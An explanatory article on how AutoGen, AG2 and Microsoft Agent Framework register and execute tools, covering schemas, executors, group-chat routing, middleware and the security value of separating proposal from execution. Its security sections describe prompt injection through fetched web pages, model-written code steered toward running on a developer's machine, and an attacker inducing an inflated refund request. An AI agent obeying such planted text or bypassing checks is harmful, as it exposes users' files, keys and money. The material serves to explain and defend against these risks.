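# Tool use in multi-agent conversation frameworks: how functions are registered, who executes them, and the security risks

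## Tools, agents and conversations between them

A multi-agent conversation framework is a software library for building programs in which several agents, most of them driven by language models, work on a task by sending one another messages. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft and three universities released AutoGen, one of the earliest and best-known frameworks. Its two main descendants are AG2 and Microsoft Agent Framework. These programs can look up records, run code, send email and issue refunds through tools, which are functions that a framework lets a language model ask to have run.

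A model only produces text, so another component has to carry out any action the text requests, such as issuing a refund. That component might act at once, check the request first, refer it to a person or ignore it. The central question about tool use in these frameworks is therefore which component has the authority to decide whether a requested action happens.

### What a tool call is

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. It has no clock, disk or network connection of its own. In an example from AG2's introductory documentation, a user types "I was born on 1995-03-25, what day was it?" A good model will often answer this correctly unaided, but the developer would like it to use a two-line Python function that gets the answer right every time by parsing the date and using a calendar library to find the weekday.

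To arrange this the developer writes a description of the function, the tool schema. It gives a name (`get_weekday`), a sentence on what the function does, and the type of each argument, in this case one string holding a date as year, month and day. The function's code stays in the application. The procedure in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, then has five steps:

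1. The application sends the model the user's question together with the schemas of the tools on offer.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the function with the arguments in the call.
4. The application sends the model a second request, which includes the function's output.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls.

In the format of OpenAI's current interface, the tool call for the birthday question would look like this:

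```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_001",
  "name": "get_weekday",
  "arguments": "{\"date_string\": \"1995-03-25\"}"
}
```

The application looks up `get_weekday`, runs it and gets the string "Saturday". It sends that string back with the same `call_id`, which ties the output to the request, and the model writes a reply telling the user that the day was a Saturday. A single response can contain several calls or none, so OpenAI advises developers to write code that handles several.

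The model receives a few lines describing each tool but not the function's code, so it cannot check whether the description matches what the code does. OpenAI inserts these descriptions, called schemas, into the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. The schemas are written in a syntax the model was trained on, and OpenAI charges for them like any other input.

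OpenAI tells developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result." The application has to run the function because nothing else will, but it can reject a call. OpenAI's sample code, for instance, raises an error if the name in a call matches no function it knows. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments the program already knows. For example, an application that already has the order number should offer a refund function without an order number parameter.

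A tool call consists of a name, some arguments and an identifier, whether it issues a refund or looks up a weekday. The format doesn't show that one moves money and the other is harmless, so only the software that receives the calls can treat them differently.

### Agents, executors and orchestrators

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal et al., 2023) defines a "conversable agent" as an entity with a particular role that exchanges messages with other such agents and keeps a context built from those messages. Its replies can come from a language model, a person, tools, or a mixture, so an agent need not contain a model. At the launch of Agent Framework, Microsoft (2025) used "agent" to mean autonomous software that can "reason about goals" and adapt as it works. The older definition is more useful for tracing responsibility because it focuses on what produces each agent's replies.

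The executor is the component that holds a tool's function and runs it. It may be a second agent, a part of the agent whose model wrote the call, or a service on another machine. AG2's original version of the weekday example has two agents. The model in `date_agent` writes the call, and `executor_agent` runs `get_weekday`, because the developer has registered the function with both. In version 1.3.4, from November 2026, AG2 gives the same function to a single agent and the framework runs it there. Microsoft uses "executor" more broadly in its Agent Framework migration guide for AutoGen users, where it means a step in a workflow graph that becomes active when its inputs are ready.

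When three or more agents share a conversation, a component called the orchestrator chooses which of them acts next. In AutoGen this was the `GroupChatManager`, which picked the next speaker and broadcast that speaker's reply to the others. The choice can follow a fixed rotation or be made by a model. In Agent Framework's "Magentic" pattern, a manager agent writes a list of tasks, revises it as work proceeds and coordinates specialised agents to complete it. Because each agent may have different tools, any text that influences a model's choice of the next agent also influences which functions can be called.

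A tool call can start a new conversation between agents, and a tool can itself be an agent. Wu and colleagues described functions that send messages to other agents when they run. Later versions of AutoGen let a developer wrap an entire agent as a tool, so a general assistant can call a mathematics expert with its own model and perhaps its own tools. A person who approves the first call may not know how many others will follow from it.

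### How AutoGen's agents reply to each other

AutoGen's distinctive idea was the automatic reply. When an agent receives a message, it runs a method named `generate_reply` and returns the result to the sender, unless a termination condition holds. A developer defines the agents and starts the conversation with one message, without having to write a loop that controls whose turn it is.

AutoGen supplied two ready-made agents, `AssistantAgent` and `UserProxyAgent`. `AssistantAgent` uses a language model. `UserProxyAgent` stands in for the user, and its replies come from a person, from running code and functions, or from both. According to AG2's documentation from that period, *Multi-agent Conversation Framework*, `UserProxyAgent` doesn't use a language model to write replies by default, but a developer can turn this on.

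With this pair, the user proxy would first send the birthday question to the assistant. The assistant's model writes a tool call, which the assistant sends back. Depending on its settings, the user proxy then asks a person for input. If the person types something, that text becomes the reply. Otherwise, the user proxy runs the function and replies with the output. The assistant's model reads "Saturday" and writes the answer. By default, the assistant's instructions also tell the model to correct its code and try again after an error, and to write the word TERMINATE when the task is complete, which ends the program. Developers can also cap the number of automatic replies in case the model never writes that word.

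The user proxy replies to a function request by running the function, and the `human_input_mode` setting determines whether a person can intervene first. With `ALWAYS`, a person gets a turn before each reply. In AG2's weekday example, the executor's setting is `NEVER`, so the call runs as soon as it arrives. That is sensible for looking up a weekday, but the developer chooses the setting before the conversation starts, without having seen any of the calls it will cover.

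Wu and colleagues counted it as a merit that the conversation needs no "extra control plane", meaning no special module in charge of the flow. Developers therefore have less code to write, but a two-agent chat has no component apart from the two agents that sees every request and could stop a harmful one. The early evidence for the design came from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. On 120 randomly selected problems from its hardest level, two of AutoGen's built-in agents, used unmodified, did better than alternatives that included ChatGPT with its Code Interpreter. This result helps to explain why developers took to the design, but it doesn't show what the executor does with a mistaken or malicious request.

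### From AutoGen to AG2 and Agent Framework

AG2's *Overview* dates AutoGen's first public preview to September 2023. On 11 November 2024 Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, two of its creators, and their collaborators announced that they were continuing it as AG2, under a new organisation. Microsoft kept developing AutoGen, and its *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* described "unfortunate confusion" over the rival copies and over access to the project's packages. Microsoft then rebuilt the library from scratch as AutoGen 0.4, which Niedtner (2025) presented to developers on 17 January 2025. The reasons given in Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* include architectural constraints and too few ways to debug a run or intervene in it. In October 2025 the company announced Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its kit for connecting models to business systems, and Microsoft (2026)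 released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026. AG2 has since rewritten its framework too, saying that the architecture it inherited made newer protocols hard to adopt, and has kept the original design as AG2 Classic. Wang and Wu (2026), in *ag2 1.3.4*, date the first stable release of the rewritten framework, AG2 1.0.0, to 27 July 2026.

Both older lines are now in maintenance, on slightly different terms. AG2's *Release History* limits AG2 Classic to critical and security fixes. Microsoft's commitment to AutoGen has weakened. In October 2025 Eric Zhu, one of AutoGen's maintainers, wrote in Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* that it would continue to receive critical bug fixes and security patches, but Microsoft now describes it as "community managed going forward" on the project's front page, *AutoGen*. The project still accepts security patches, but Microsoft no longer makes clear who will write them,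 so a team that runs AutoGen in production may have to write its own.

Until 2026, the package `ag2` contained the original framework, which programs load with `import autogen`. From version 1.0, the package contains the new framework and no longer provides that import, so upgrading without other changes breaks older programs. AG2 has also published two package names for Classic, `ag2-classic` in its installation instructions and `autogen` in the Classic documentation.

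The newer frameworks are changing quickly, so a statement about how "AutoGen" or "AG2" runs a tool means little without a version number. AG2 put out eighteen releases between 27 July and 22 November 2026. Agent Framework is still expanding, and *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production* (Dresher, 2026) described the general release of an extension for durable agents on 1 December.

### Outside tools and outside text

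The weekday function is about as safe as a tool can be, because the developer wrote it, it runs inside the developer's program, and it returns the name of a day. Tools in real applications lack some of these properties, and three terms describe what they have instead.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, is a standard that lets separate servers offer tools to AI applications. An agent can discover and call a server's tools at run time, so the developer does not have to write a connection for each one. The server executes the tools, and it may be a program that somebody else wrote. Microsoft warns AutoGen's users to connect only to servers they trust, since a server may run commands on the user's machine or expose sensitive information.

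In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material a model will read, and the model treats that text as instructions. A tool that fetches web pages, for example, returns whatever text the page contains, which enters the model's input alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question. If the page contains an instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the model may write a tool call to do so.

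Remote code execution means that an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. In most software this takes a bug, but a conversation framework can allow it through an intended feature, because the user proxy is designed to run code that a model wrote. AG2's starter example for the original framework disables the use of Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, so the user proxy runs this code directly on the developer's own computer. An outsider who could steer the model's output could therefore steer what runs there.

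## Registering one function with two agents

In AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 Classic, a developer registers a function twice, once with the agent whose model can generate calls to it and once with the agent that will run it. Microsoft's *Tool Use*, a chapter of the AutoGen 0.2 tutorial, presents tools as a way to control what agents do. Limiting an agent's actions is hard when it writes its own code, but an agent with tools can only request functions that the developer chose in advance. The chapter's worked example is a calculator that performs one operation at a time on two whole numbers. It is a good test case because one call fails and the final answer is slightly wrong.

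### The two registrations

The tutorial has two agents, `assistant`, which has a language model, and `user_proxy`, which has none. Two lines connect them to the calculator:

```python
assistant.register_for_llm(
    name="calculator", description="A simple calculator")(calculator)
user_proxy.register_for_execution(name="calculator")(calculator)
```

The first line sets up the proposing agent by calling `register_for_llm`, which builds a tool schema from the function and adds it to `llm_config["tools"]`, a list in the settings the assistant uses whenever it calls its model. Both agents belong to the class `ConversableAgent`. According to the source code AG2 publishes for that class, this registration raises an error if the agent has no model settings or the function has no description.

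The second line sets up the user proxy as the executor. `register_for_execution` stores the function in the proxy's `_function_map` dictionary under the key `calculator`. The assistant now has a description to send to its model, and the user proxy can look up the Python function by name, but only the name `calculator` links the two.

In AG2's version of the class, the proposing agent also keeps the whole tool object, including the function, in a second list named `_tools`. The method that runs tool calls looks up functions in a separate dictionary and never reads that list. The assistant therefore still can't run the calculator in response to a call, even though it holds the function.

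A developer can also make both registrations at once:

```python
register_function(
    calculator,
    caller=assistant,
    executor=user_proxy,
    name="calculator",
    description="A simple calculator",
)
```

Here `caller` means the proposing agent.

In a third form, shown in AG2's weekday example, the two registrations are decorators, which are lines placed directly above a function's definition that modify the function. The first decorator to run wraps the function in a tool object, and the second reads the name from that object, so the developer needs to supply a name at most once. With separate lines like the tutorial's, each registration starts from the plain function. If the developer mistyped one of the names, the model would call the function by a different name from the one registered with the executor.

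All of this applies to AutoGen 0.2 and AG2 Classic but not to AutoGen 0.4, although some guides mix up the versions. For instance, codehalwell's *AG2 (AutoGen 2.0)* lists an enhanced `ConversableAgent` and the layered architecture of AutoGen 0.4 as features of the same product, so a reader could easily conclude that `register_for_llm` works in 0.4. Microsoft's *Migration Guide for v0.2 to v0.4* explains that tool use in 0.2 requires one agent to propose calls and another to execute them. In 0.4, the developer passes a list of functions to a single `AssistantAgent`, which does both, and `UserProxyAgent` only collects input from a person.

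### From type hints to a schema

Developers who use OpenAI's interface directly write their schemas by hand. AutoGen 0.2 generates them from the function's signature, from the description, and from type hints, which are Python's optional labels for the kind of value an argument holds. The calculator begins like this:

```python
Operator = Literal["+", "-", "*", "/"]

def calculator(a: int, b: int,
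               operator: Annotated[Operator, "operator"]) -> int:
```

AutoGen turns that into the following schema (with the entries reordered here for reading):

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "calculator",
    "description": "A simple calculator",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "required": ["a", "b", "operator"],
      "properties": {
        "a": {"type": "integer", "description": "a"},
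        "b": {"type": "integer", "description": "b"},
        "operator": {"type": "string",
                     "enum": ["+", "-", "*", "/"],
                     "description": "operator"}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The hint `int` has become `integer`. `Literal`, which lists the values an argument may take, has become an `enum` listing the four operators the model can choose from. The text inside `Annotated` has become the operator's description. The two numbers have no such text, so AutoGen has used their names as descriptions, which doesn't help the model much. AG2's weekday function has a more useful description. Its date argument is described as "Format: YYYY-MM-DD", and the function fails if the date is in any other format.

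For more complicated inputs, a developer can describe the argument with Pydantic, a Python library for defining structured data. The tutorial's second version of the calculator takes one argument called `input`, an object that contains the two numbers and the operator, and the generated schema has the same nested shape. The tool's new description, that it "accepts nested expression as input", isn't quite right because the object still holds a single operation on two integers. This caused no problem in the tutorial's run, where the model worked through a longer calculation in five separate calls.

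The tutorial advises developers to give a type for the return value too, as a hint to the agent, but neither of the schemas it prints contains a return type. The developer has to put any details the model needs about the result, such as its unit or how the function rounds it, in the description.

Nothing in this process checks that the description matches what the function does. AG2's *Auto Generated Agent Chat*, a notebook that demonstrates both styles of registration, contains such a mismatch. It defines `exec_python` to run Python and `exec_sh` to run shell scripts, but registers `exec_python` under the name `sh`, with the description "run a shell script and return the execution result." The model therefore receives a shell script tool whose only argument is described as "Valid Python cell to execute." If the model sends a shell script, the executor will pass it to a Python interpreter.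 Both registrations succeed without an error, and `exec_sh` is never used.

### One call, step by step

Every `ConversableAgent` has the same list of reply functions and tries them in order until one produces a reply. The functions check for termination and human input first, then handle function calls in an older format, tool calls in the current format, and code blocks, and call the language model last. The two agents in the tutorial behave differently because the user proxy has a function map and no model, while the assistant has a model and an empty function map.

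AG2's source is a later copy of the class than Microsoft's 0.2 file, and the wording of some error messages differs. The sequence still matches the tutorial's console output. A successful call to the calculator goes as follows:

1. The user proxy sends the assistant an arithmetic question. The message contains no tool calls or code for the assistant to run, so the assistant reaches the last reply function, `generate_oai_reply`, which sends its model the conversation and the schemas.
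2. The model returns a tool call with an identifier, the name `calculator` and a string of arguments. The assistant sends this to the user proxy as its reply.
3. The user proxy checks for termination and human input. Its `human_input_mode` is `NEVER`, so it moves on without asking anyone and reaches `generate_tool_calls_reply`, which reads the list of calls in the latest message.
4. For each call, `execute_function` looks up the name in `_function_map`.
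5. If the name is there, the method parses the string of arguments as JSON, a standard text format for data, and calls the function with the resulting values.
6. The user proxy puts the function's output in a message with the role `tool` and the identifier from the original call, and sends it back.
7. The assistant finds no new tool calls in that message, so it reaches its model again, this time with the output in the conversation. The model writes either an answer or another call.

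The framework looks up the function name before it parses the arguments, although descriptions of tool calling often reverse the order. A call with an unknown name and malformed arguments therefore produces only the message that the function was not found.

The model receives errors as ordinary text. If it asks the calculator to divide by zero, Python raises an error, `execute_function` catches it, and the model receives "Error: division by zero" as the result of its call. This lets the model correct its own mistakes without extra code from the developer. `execute_function` also returns a true-or-false value for whether the function succeeded, but `generate_tool_calls_reply` discards it. Errors and normal results therefore have the same form, and the model can distinguish them only by their wording.

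A message can contain several calls. In the ordinary version of the method, the executor runs them one at a time, in the order the model listed them. The asynchronous version starts them all together and waits for the results. The identifiers don't control the order in which the functions take effect. If one tool depends on another, for example by reading a file the other creates, the asynchronous version may start it before the other has finished.

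### The calculator's answer

In the tutorial, the user proxy asks for the value of (44232 + 13312 / (232 - 32)) * 5. The assistant's model makes four calls.

| Call | `a` | `b` | Operator | Result returned | Exact value at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13312 | 232 - 32 | / | JSON error | – |
| 2 | 13312 | 200 | / | 66 | 66.56 |
| 3 | 44232 | 66 | + | 44298 | 44298.56 |
| 4 | 44298 | 5 | * | 221490 | 221492.8 |

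In the first call, the model wrote the expression `232 - 32` where the schema specifies an integer. JSON doesn't allow arithmetic, so the parser stopped at the minus sign, since only a comma or a closing brace could follow the number there. The calculator never ran, and the console shows no "EXECUTING FUNCTION" line for this call. This matches the source code, in which AG2's method prints that line only after the arguments have parsed. The model received the error under the failed call's identifier, then wrote a new call with a new identifier and 200 in place of the expression. None of the four calls subtracts 32 from 232, so the model must have done that step itself.

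AutoGen parses the arguments as data, so it rejects arithmetic expressions. Passing the text to Python's `eval`, which computes any expression it receives, would allow arithmetic but would also run any other Python expression the model wrote, including one that deleted files. The protection from parsing ends once the function has its arguments, because text that is valid data can also be a script. The notebook's `exec_python`, for example, takes a string and runs it.

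The remaining calls ran without errors, but the answer is still wrong. The calculator divides with `int(a / b)`, which drops everything after the decimal point, so 66.56 became 66. The final multiplication turned the missing 0.56 into an error of 2.8. Microsoft's tutorial then checks the result with a line of Python and reports that "The answer is correct." That line also wraps the division in `int`, so it produces the same wrong number. The tutorial makes the same mistake in the second worked example, where it confirms a result of 708 for a calculation whose exact value is 708 and a third.

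For all three calls, the executor found the right function, passed it the right arguments and returned its output under the right identifier. But correct dispatch doesn't guarantee that the function does what the model expects. The model had only the description "A simple calculator", and most people would expect a simple calculator to divide 13312 by 200 correctly. Removing `int` from the division would fix only part of the problem, because the schema would still specify integer arguments and the next step needs 66.56. The developer would also have to change the argument types, or else say in the description that division drops the remainder.

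An error of 2.8 is harmless in a tutorial, but the same fault in a tool that calculates refunds would also pass through every step of the conversation, and the final message would give the wrong amount just as plainly.

### Mismatched registrations

If the developer registers the calculator with the assistant but not with the user proxy, the model still receives the schema and can call the function, but the user proxy replies "Error: Function calculator not found." The model may then do the sum itself, apologise, or repeat the call. With human input switched off, nobody intervenes before the conversation reaches a limit on turns or automatic replies. AG2's default limit is 100 consecutive automatic replies. The mistake is easy to make in AG2's version of the class because its constructor accepts a list of `functions` but registers them only for the model.

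Registering the function with the executor but not the assistant causes a failure that is harder to notice. The model doesn't receive the function's schema and has no reason to call it, so the user gets an answer produced without the tool. A call with the right name would still run, because `execute_function` looks up the name in the executor's own map and doesn't check whether the sender was ever given the tool.

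If a developer registers two functions under the same name with the same agent, the second replaces the first. The tutorial uses this to replace its first calculator with the second, and it updates both agents. If it had updated only the assistant, the model would have sent a single argument called `input` to a function that expects `a`, `b` and `operator`, and Python would have raised an error.

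The accidental version is worse when several proposing agents share one executor. Suppose a flights agent and a hotels agent each have a tool called `cancel`, and the developer registers the hotel function second. Each agent keeps its own schema, so each model still gets the right tool description. But the executor's map can hold only one function called `cancel`, which is now the hotel function. When the flights agent calls `cancel` for booking 6841, the executor passes that number to the hotel function. If both functions take a booking number, no error appears in the conversation. AG2 does print a warning at registration, "Function 'cancel' is being overridden", unless the developer has turned such warnings off. Longer names like `cancel_flight` would avoid the problem.

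The `can_execute_function` method in AG2's class checks whether an agent's map contains a given name. A developer could use it at start-up to confirm that the intended executor's map contains every name in the proposing agent's schemas. This would catch a forgotten registration or a misspelt name, but it would not detect that `cancel` is mapped to the wrong function.

### Speaking order in a group chat

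Even when both registrations are correct, a call can fail if the wrong agent speaks next. AG2's documentation for Classic says the executor must always follow the agent that suggests a tool. Two agents that take turns satisfy this rule automatically, but in a group chat the `GroupChatManager` might choose a different agent.

The default selection method, `auto`, uses a language model to choose the next speaker. According to AG2's group chat reference, the model receives the conversation and a list of roles and must return one name. If it names several agents or none, the manager queries it again, by default up to two more times, and then falls back on the next agent in the list. The developer can instead have speakers chosen at random, in rotation, by a person or by a custom function.

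A model that chooses the next speaker from a list of roles could easily pick an agent that lacks the function being called. The frameworks therefore have a setting, `func_call_filter`, which is on by default. When the latest message proposes a function call, it limits the next speaker to agents whose function map includes that function's name. Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat* documents the setting for AutoGen 0.2, and AG2 has kept it.

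AG2's guide *Tools* gives an airline example of a group chat with tools. A sales agent can propose `buy_airplane_ticket`, a cancellation agent can propose `cancel_airplane_ticket`, and a user proxy executes both. In the printed run, the user asks for a ticket from New York to Los Angeles. The manager picks the sales agent, which proposes the purchase, and then picks the user proxy. The user presses Enter without typing anything, and the function returns ticket number 6841.

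The cancellation agent speaks next. Although it had no part in the purchase, it announces that the booking has succeeded, and when the manager picks it again, it repeats the announcement. This can happen because the filter limits which agents may run a call, but not which may respond to the result. In a two-agent chat, the output always returns to the agent that requested it, whereas a group chat manager broadcasts it to all the other participants as input to their models and then chooses the next speaker, so any of them may act on it.

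In the printed run, when the user writes "Cancel it", the cancellation agent calls `cancel_flight_ticket` and the user proxy runs it, but the code on the same page registers the function as `cancel_airplane_ticket`. The output presumably comes from an earlier version of the example. With the published code, calling `cancel_flight_ticket` would produce a "not found" error instead of cancelling the ticket.

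Custom speaking orders caused a more serious problem. *GroupChat with function calling and custom speaker selection does not work* (YagnaDeepika, 2024), a bug report about AutoGen 0.2.26, describes a chat between a planner, a coder and an administrator. The planner could propose `planner_function`, the coder could propose `coder_function`, and the administrator was the executor for both. The program worked with `auto` speaker selection, but when a custom function chose the speakers, it produced "Error: Function planner_function not found." The administrator's function map contained both functions, so registration was not at fault.

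The error occurred because the custom function sent the conversation from the planner to the coder before the administrator, so the coder was the first to receive the planner's proposed call. The coder is a `ConversableAgent` like the others, so it tried to run the call before consulting its model and didn't find the function in its own function map. The error message was correct about the coder, but it did not indicate that the administrator had the function and never got a chance to run it.

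Eric Zhu confirmed that a custom selection function has to include the logic for picking the executor. The contributor yiranwu0 supplied a two-line fix. The function should check whether the last message contains tool calls and, if so, return the administrator, or return `auto` to fall back on the default method. AG2's documentation for Classic still describes custom selection the same way. After each reply, the framework runs the developer's function, and the agent it returns speaks next.

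Zhu also suggested that the framework could make the switch automatically whenever a tool call appears. Another contributor, joshkyh, objected that this could override a developer's deliberate choice. If three agents hold overlapping sets of tools and the custom function has picked agent A, an automatic switch to `auto` might let a model pick B or C. The objection has some merit when the agents run under different permissions, because the function's name alone doesn't determine which agent should run it. In the bug report, only one agent held the function, so the automatic switch would have worked.

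By the end of the discussion, Zhu was proposing to drop separate executors and let agents run their own tools. Microsoft did so in AutoGen 0.4. The migration guide says "We have observed numerous issues with this approach" about the 0.2 design and gives two examples. Tool calls did not always reach the right agent, and some models could not accept the messages. The second problem follows from broadcasting, which puts tool calls and their results into every participant's history, even if an agent's model doesn't support function calling.

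AG2's *Tools and Functions* explains that a tool's output can now determine which agent speaks next in a group chat. When it does, the manager doesn't have to infer the next speaker from the conversation.

### Tool use inside one agent

AutoGen 0.2 could already keep tool calls out of the main conversation by using a nested chat, in which an agent that receives a message talks privately with other agents before it replies. Microsoft's tutorial recommends nested chats for developers who want an agent to use tools internally, as OpenAI's Assistants did, and calls the private exchange an "internal monologue".

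The developer sets this up with `register_nested_chats`, which takes a queue of inner conversations and a trigger that specifies which senders start them. According to AG2's reference, the nested chat by default comes directly after the check for termination and human input in the list of reply functions. When a matching message arrives, the agent therefore starts the inner conversation before it looks for tool calls or asks its model for a reply. In the inner conversation, one agent proposes calls and another executes them, and the function must still be registered with both. When they finish, the outer agent replies with a summary, which by default is the last message of the inner chat.

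A nested chat solves the routing problem because the group's manager never receives a tool call that needs an executor. Agents whose models lack function calling receive only ordinary text. The drawback is that agents outside the nested chat don't receive the intermediate steps. If the calculator ran in one, they would receive the result, 221490, but not the rejected first call or the suspicious 66. They therefore couldn't detect that 13312 divided by 200 should have a fractional part.

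AG2's later version of `ConversableAgent` can create the second agent itself. When a developer calls the asynchronous method `a_run` on one agent without naming a recipient, the framework creates an executor called "user", gives it the tools and starts a conversation between the two. The executor's human input mode is `NEVER` unless the developer asks for user input. Registration and message exchange work as before, even though the program appears to contain only one agent.

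In AutoGen 0.4, an `AssistantAgent` publishes the response from its own tools to the group. Developers can still use nested chat by building it into a custom agent, and the application controls what passes between the inner and outer conversations. A completed run returns a list of messages that includes the agents' private tool calls, so developers can check afterwards how an answer was produced.

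## What separating proposal from execution protects

Splitting a tool between two agents adds very little protection, even though the agent that reads outside text can't run anything and the agent that runs functions has no model for an attacker to mislead. Microsoft therefore gave up very little security when it moved execution into the proposing agent in AutoGen 0.4. Both before and after the change, a model writes a request and ordinary code carries it out, so safety depends on the checks a developer puts in that code.

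### Four places to run a function

AutoGen and its successors offer four arrangements between them.

| Arrangement | Where the function runs | Whose credentials it uses | Where a developer can add a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate executing agent (AutoGen 0.2, AG2 Classic) | In the application | The application's | In the executor or the function |
| One agent that proposes and runs (AutoGen 0.4, Agent Framework, AG2 1.0) | In the application | The application's | In the agent, around the tool or in the function |
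| Model provider's servers | On the provider's machines | The provider's, plus any the application sends | In settings sent with the request |
| MCP server | In the server's own process, local or remote | The server's, plus a token from the application | Before the call leaves the application, and on the server |

A function has the same access whether one agent both proposes and executes the call or two agents in the same program split the work. In AG2's weekday example for Classic, `date_agent` and `executor_agent` are objects in one Python program, so the function has that program's access to files, the network and stored keys whichever agent executes it. In AutoGen 0.4 and later, as Microsoft's *Agents* explains, the agent runs its tools within the same call to `run` that queried the model. The function still runs with the program's access.

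Tools that run on the provider's servers are a bigger change. AG2's *Built-in Provider Tools* lists twelve of them, including web search, code execution and image generation. Microsoft notes that some providers run such tools during inference, while the model is still producing its response. By the time the application receives that response, the search or code has already run, so the application can record what happened but can't refuse it.

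The developer can still restrict these tools in advance. With Anthropic's models, for example, a request can limit web searches to certain domains and cap their number. But AG2 silently ignores web search settings that a provider doesn't support. An `allowed_domains` list works with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI but not with Gemini, so a developer who switches to Gemini loses that restriction.

Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages has a setting, `url_sources`, that can exclude addresses a user typed and allow only those a particular tool returned. A list of domains can't do this because it ignores who supplied the address. When AG2 tested the default setting on 19 September 2026, the tool fetched both addresses that came only from a user's message and addresses that came only from a tool's result.

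A model provider may define a tool without running it. Anthropic defines a tool called `bash_20250124` for shell commands but leaves the application to run them, and AG2 runs them on the developer's own machine by default. By contrast, the shell in Anthropic's code execution tool runs in Anthropic's container.

An MCP server holds the functions, and AG2's `MCPToolkit` connects to the server and presents its tools to the model as ordinary functions. A table in AG2's *MCP Servers* lists AG2 as the executor of these calls, but AG2 only sends the request, and the server runs the code. The application may use a token to access the server, and the server may need its own credentials for the service behind it, such as a GitHub account. If AG2 starts the server as a local program, the developer can choose which environment variables to give it. If the developer leaves that setting empty, the server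 inherits all of the application's variables, which often include keys to unrelated services.

The model provider can also connect to an MCP server directly. With `MCPServerTool`, AG2 sends the server's address and token to the provider, which makes the calls from its own machines. The token leaves the developer's infrastructure with every request, and no application code runs between the model's request and the server. Microsoft offers something similar through Foundry, its cloud service for agents. An example in Microsoft's *Using MCP tools with Foundry Agents* connects one agent to two servers, running documentation searches automatically but requiring a person's approval for GitHub operations. The developer keeps some control but has to trust Foundry to enforce the approval setting.

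### Middleware

Middleware is code that a framework runs around a step such as a tool call. It can inspect the call, change it, block it or alter the result. In AG2 1.0, middleware for a refund tool could look like this:

```python
async def refunds_open(call_next, event, context):
    if not context.variables.get("refunds_open"):
        return ToolResultEvent.from_call(
            event, result="Refunds are closed.")
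    return await call_next(event, context)

@tool(middleware=[refunds_open])
def issue_refund(order_id: str) -> str:
    ...
```

`call_next` stands for the rest of the chain, which ends with the function itself. If refunds are closed, the middleware returns without calling `call_next`, so `issue_refund` never runs and the model receives "Refunds are closed." as the result. Nothing in the conversation can change this outcome, as long as only the application can set `refunds_open`.

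AG2 lets developers wrap middleware around the whole turn, and around each model call, tool call and request for human input within it. If there are several pieces of middleware, they start in the order the developer lists them and finish in reverse order. Agent-wide middleware wraps around any middleware attached to a particular tool, so an agent-wide log also records the calls that a tool's own check refuses.

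Agent Framework works in much the same way, with separate middleware for agent runs, function calls and requests to the model. In a sample from Microsoft's *Agent Middleware*, `SecurityAgentMiddleware` blocks a run if the latest message contains "password" or "secret". It stops the sample question, which asks for the weather service's password, but it would also stop a customer who had forgotten a password, and it would allow a request for a "passcode". Because it checks the message that starts the run, it never examines the tool calls that follow. Function middleware would be a better place to protect a tool, since it receives the function and its validated arguments just before the call.

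Middleware also doesn't cover every tool call. AG2 can wrap calls to an MCP server when it makes the connection itself, but not when the provider does. In the .NET version of Agent Framework, function middleware works only with agents that use `FunctionInvokingChatClient`, so a check added to another kind of agent may not run.

### The argument for a separate executor

The security argument for separating proposal from execution has four premises:

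1. The model can't act alone.
2. Every action passes through the executor.
3. The executor applies a check.
4. The check doesn't depend on text an attacker controls.

If all four conditions hold, an attacker who fully controls the model's output can still cause only the actions the check allows. A developer would then not have to worry about whether the model had resisted every attempt to mislead it. Most applications don't meet all four, though, and adding a second agent helps with only some of them.

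When the application runs the functions, the model can't act alone. This is true in both AutoGen 0.2 and 0.4. The exception is tools that run on the provider's servers, where the provider supplies both the model and the executor, and the two behave as one service from the application's side.

Actions can bypass a check at the executor in several ways. In AutoGen 0.2, the user proxy handles tool calls and blocks of model-written code with different reply functions. If a developer adds a limit to the refund tool but leaves code execution on, a model that can't get a large refund through the tool might write Python that contacts the payment service directly. This would work if the code could access the service's key. AG2's documentation for Classic also includes an exception to the two-agent pattern, in which a single agent uses OpenAI's `apply_patch` to create files in a project folder and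 the developer never registers an executor.

Even a call that passes through the executor can contain more than one action. The `exec_python` function in AG2's notebook takes a whole program as its argument, so one approved call might read a file, contact a server and then delete the file. When a tool starts another agent, the new agent's calls go to whichever executor that agent uses.

Separating proposal from execution gives the developer a place to check tool calls, but the developer still has to write the check. AutoGen's two-agent design can seem to include one already. AG2's `executor_agent`, which has no model and never asks a person for input, catches malformed requests but not harmful ones. If the tool issued refunds, the executor would run any call with a registered name and usable arguments, regardless of who received the money.

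Wu and colleagues warned that letting agents change external environments through code or function calls could be dangerous, and told developers to put safeguards in place. They advised starting with a person involved at every step, then considering turning off human input after some success on a small scale. If that person is an application's only check, following this advice removes the check just as the number of calls is about to grow.

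A check is independent of an attacker's text if it relies on facts that the text can't change. For a refund, the executor could look up the order and refuse to return more than the customer paid. An attacker might cause the model to request £5,000 for a £50 order, but the executor would reject the request because the order record would still show £50. The attacker could still get an undeserved refund of £50, because the executor checks only the amount, not whether a refund is due.

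Wu and colleagues tested a check of this kind in a chess game played through conversation. A board agent compared every proposed move with the standard rules and sent illegal moves back to the player. When they removed the board agent and instead told the players to make only legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the game. The players had the rule in their instructions either way, so enforcement made the difference. Chess is unusually easy to check, however, because a program can decide whether any move is legal. No program can decide every question about whether code is safe or a refund is justified, so developers often give those questions to another model.

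### The Safeguard experiment

Wu and colleagues used a model as a reviewer in their version of OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains by writing code for an optimisation program. A user might ask what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. The system has three agents, and it handles the question as follows:

1. The Commander passes the question to the Writer, whose model writes code that adds the restriction.
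2. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, whose model looks for malicious code and leaks of information.
3. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and asks the Writer to interpret the output. The answer might be that total costs would rise by 10.5%.
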